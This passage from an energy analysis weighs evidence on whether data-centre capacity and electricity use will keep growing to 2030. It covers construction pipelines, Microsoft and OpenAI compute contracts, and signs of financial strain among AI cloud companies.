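The best evidence for continued growth is the capacity already built or under construction. Cleanview counts 65 GW operating in the US and 58 GW under construction, a total of 123 GW, probably of facility power. If sites request about 15% more grid capacity than their peak needs, as the example site does, that total corresponds to about 142 GW of interconnection capacity, close to Berkeley Lab's central projection of 148 GW for 2030. Some old data centres will close, and Cleanview's definitions differ from Berkeley Lab's, but developers started 38 GW in the past year and have perhaps two years left to start buildings that could open by 2030.

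Large customers have also signed contracts. SemiAnalysis estimates that Microsoft has contracted more than 10 GW, or about $300 billion in new commitments, because it urgently needs computing capacity. The IEA reports that the main AI model providers tripled their active users and increased revenue fivefold in a year. It also tracks 93 AI sites whose capacity rose from less than 2 GW to 17 GW in two years and would reach about 50 GW when complete.

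The best argument for a stall is that the later years depend on money companies have not yet committed. Nobody has ordered most of the chips that Berkeley Lab expects to be shipped in 2029 and 2030. If investors stopped lending, chip orders could fall within months, while builders would still finish the halls they had started. Data centre capacity would then keep growing for a year or two even as electricity use levelled off. The 2007 projection was too high for a similar reason, because companies bought far fewer servers than IDC had forecast.

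There are some signs of financial strain. The IEA found that by February 2026 shares in specialist AI cloud companies had lost almost all of the past year's gains. Asianet Newsable reports that a fund holding such companies fell more than 43% between the start of 2026 and November. One of the contracts behind the boom also looks too small to cover the cost of its data centres. SemiAnalysis estimates that OpenAI's $250 billion agreement with Microsoft covers about 7 GW, or $36 million per megawatt over the whole contract. Building and equipping a megawatt costs $40 million to $50 million, so either the 7 GW is an overestimate or Microsoft will need other revenue from the same machines. However, Epoch AI concluded in August 2026, based on Anthropic's expansion, that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

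In the IEA's pessimistic case, slow AI adoption and supply problems make data centres' worldwide electricity use level off at around 700 TWh, still 44% more than in 2025. Faster growth than this seems likely until about 2028, because most of the buildings for those years already have foundations. Later years are much less certain, and the first good evidence about them will be the chip orders and construction starts of 2027.
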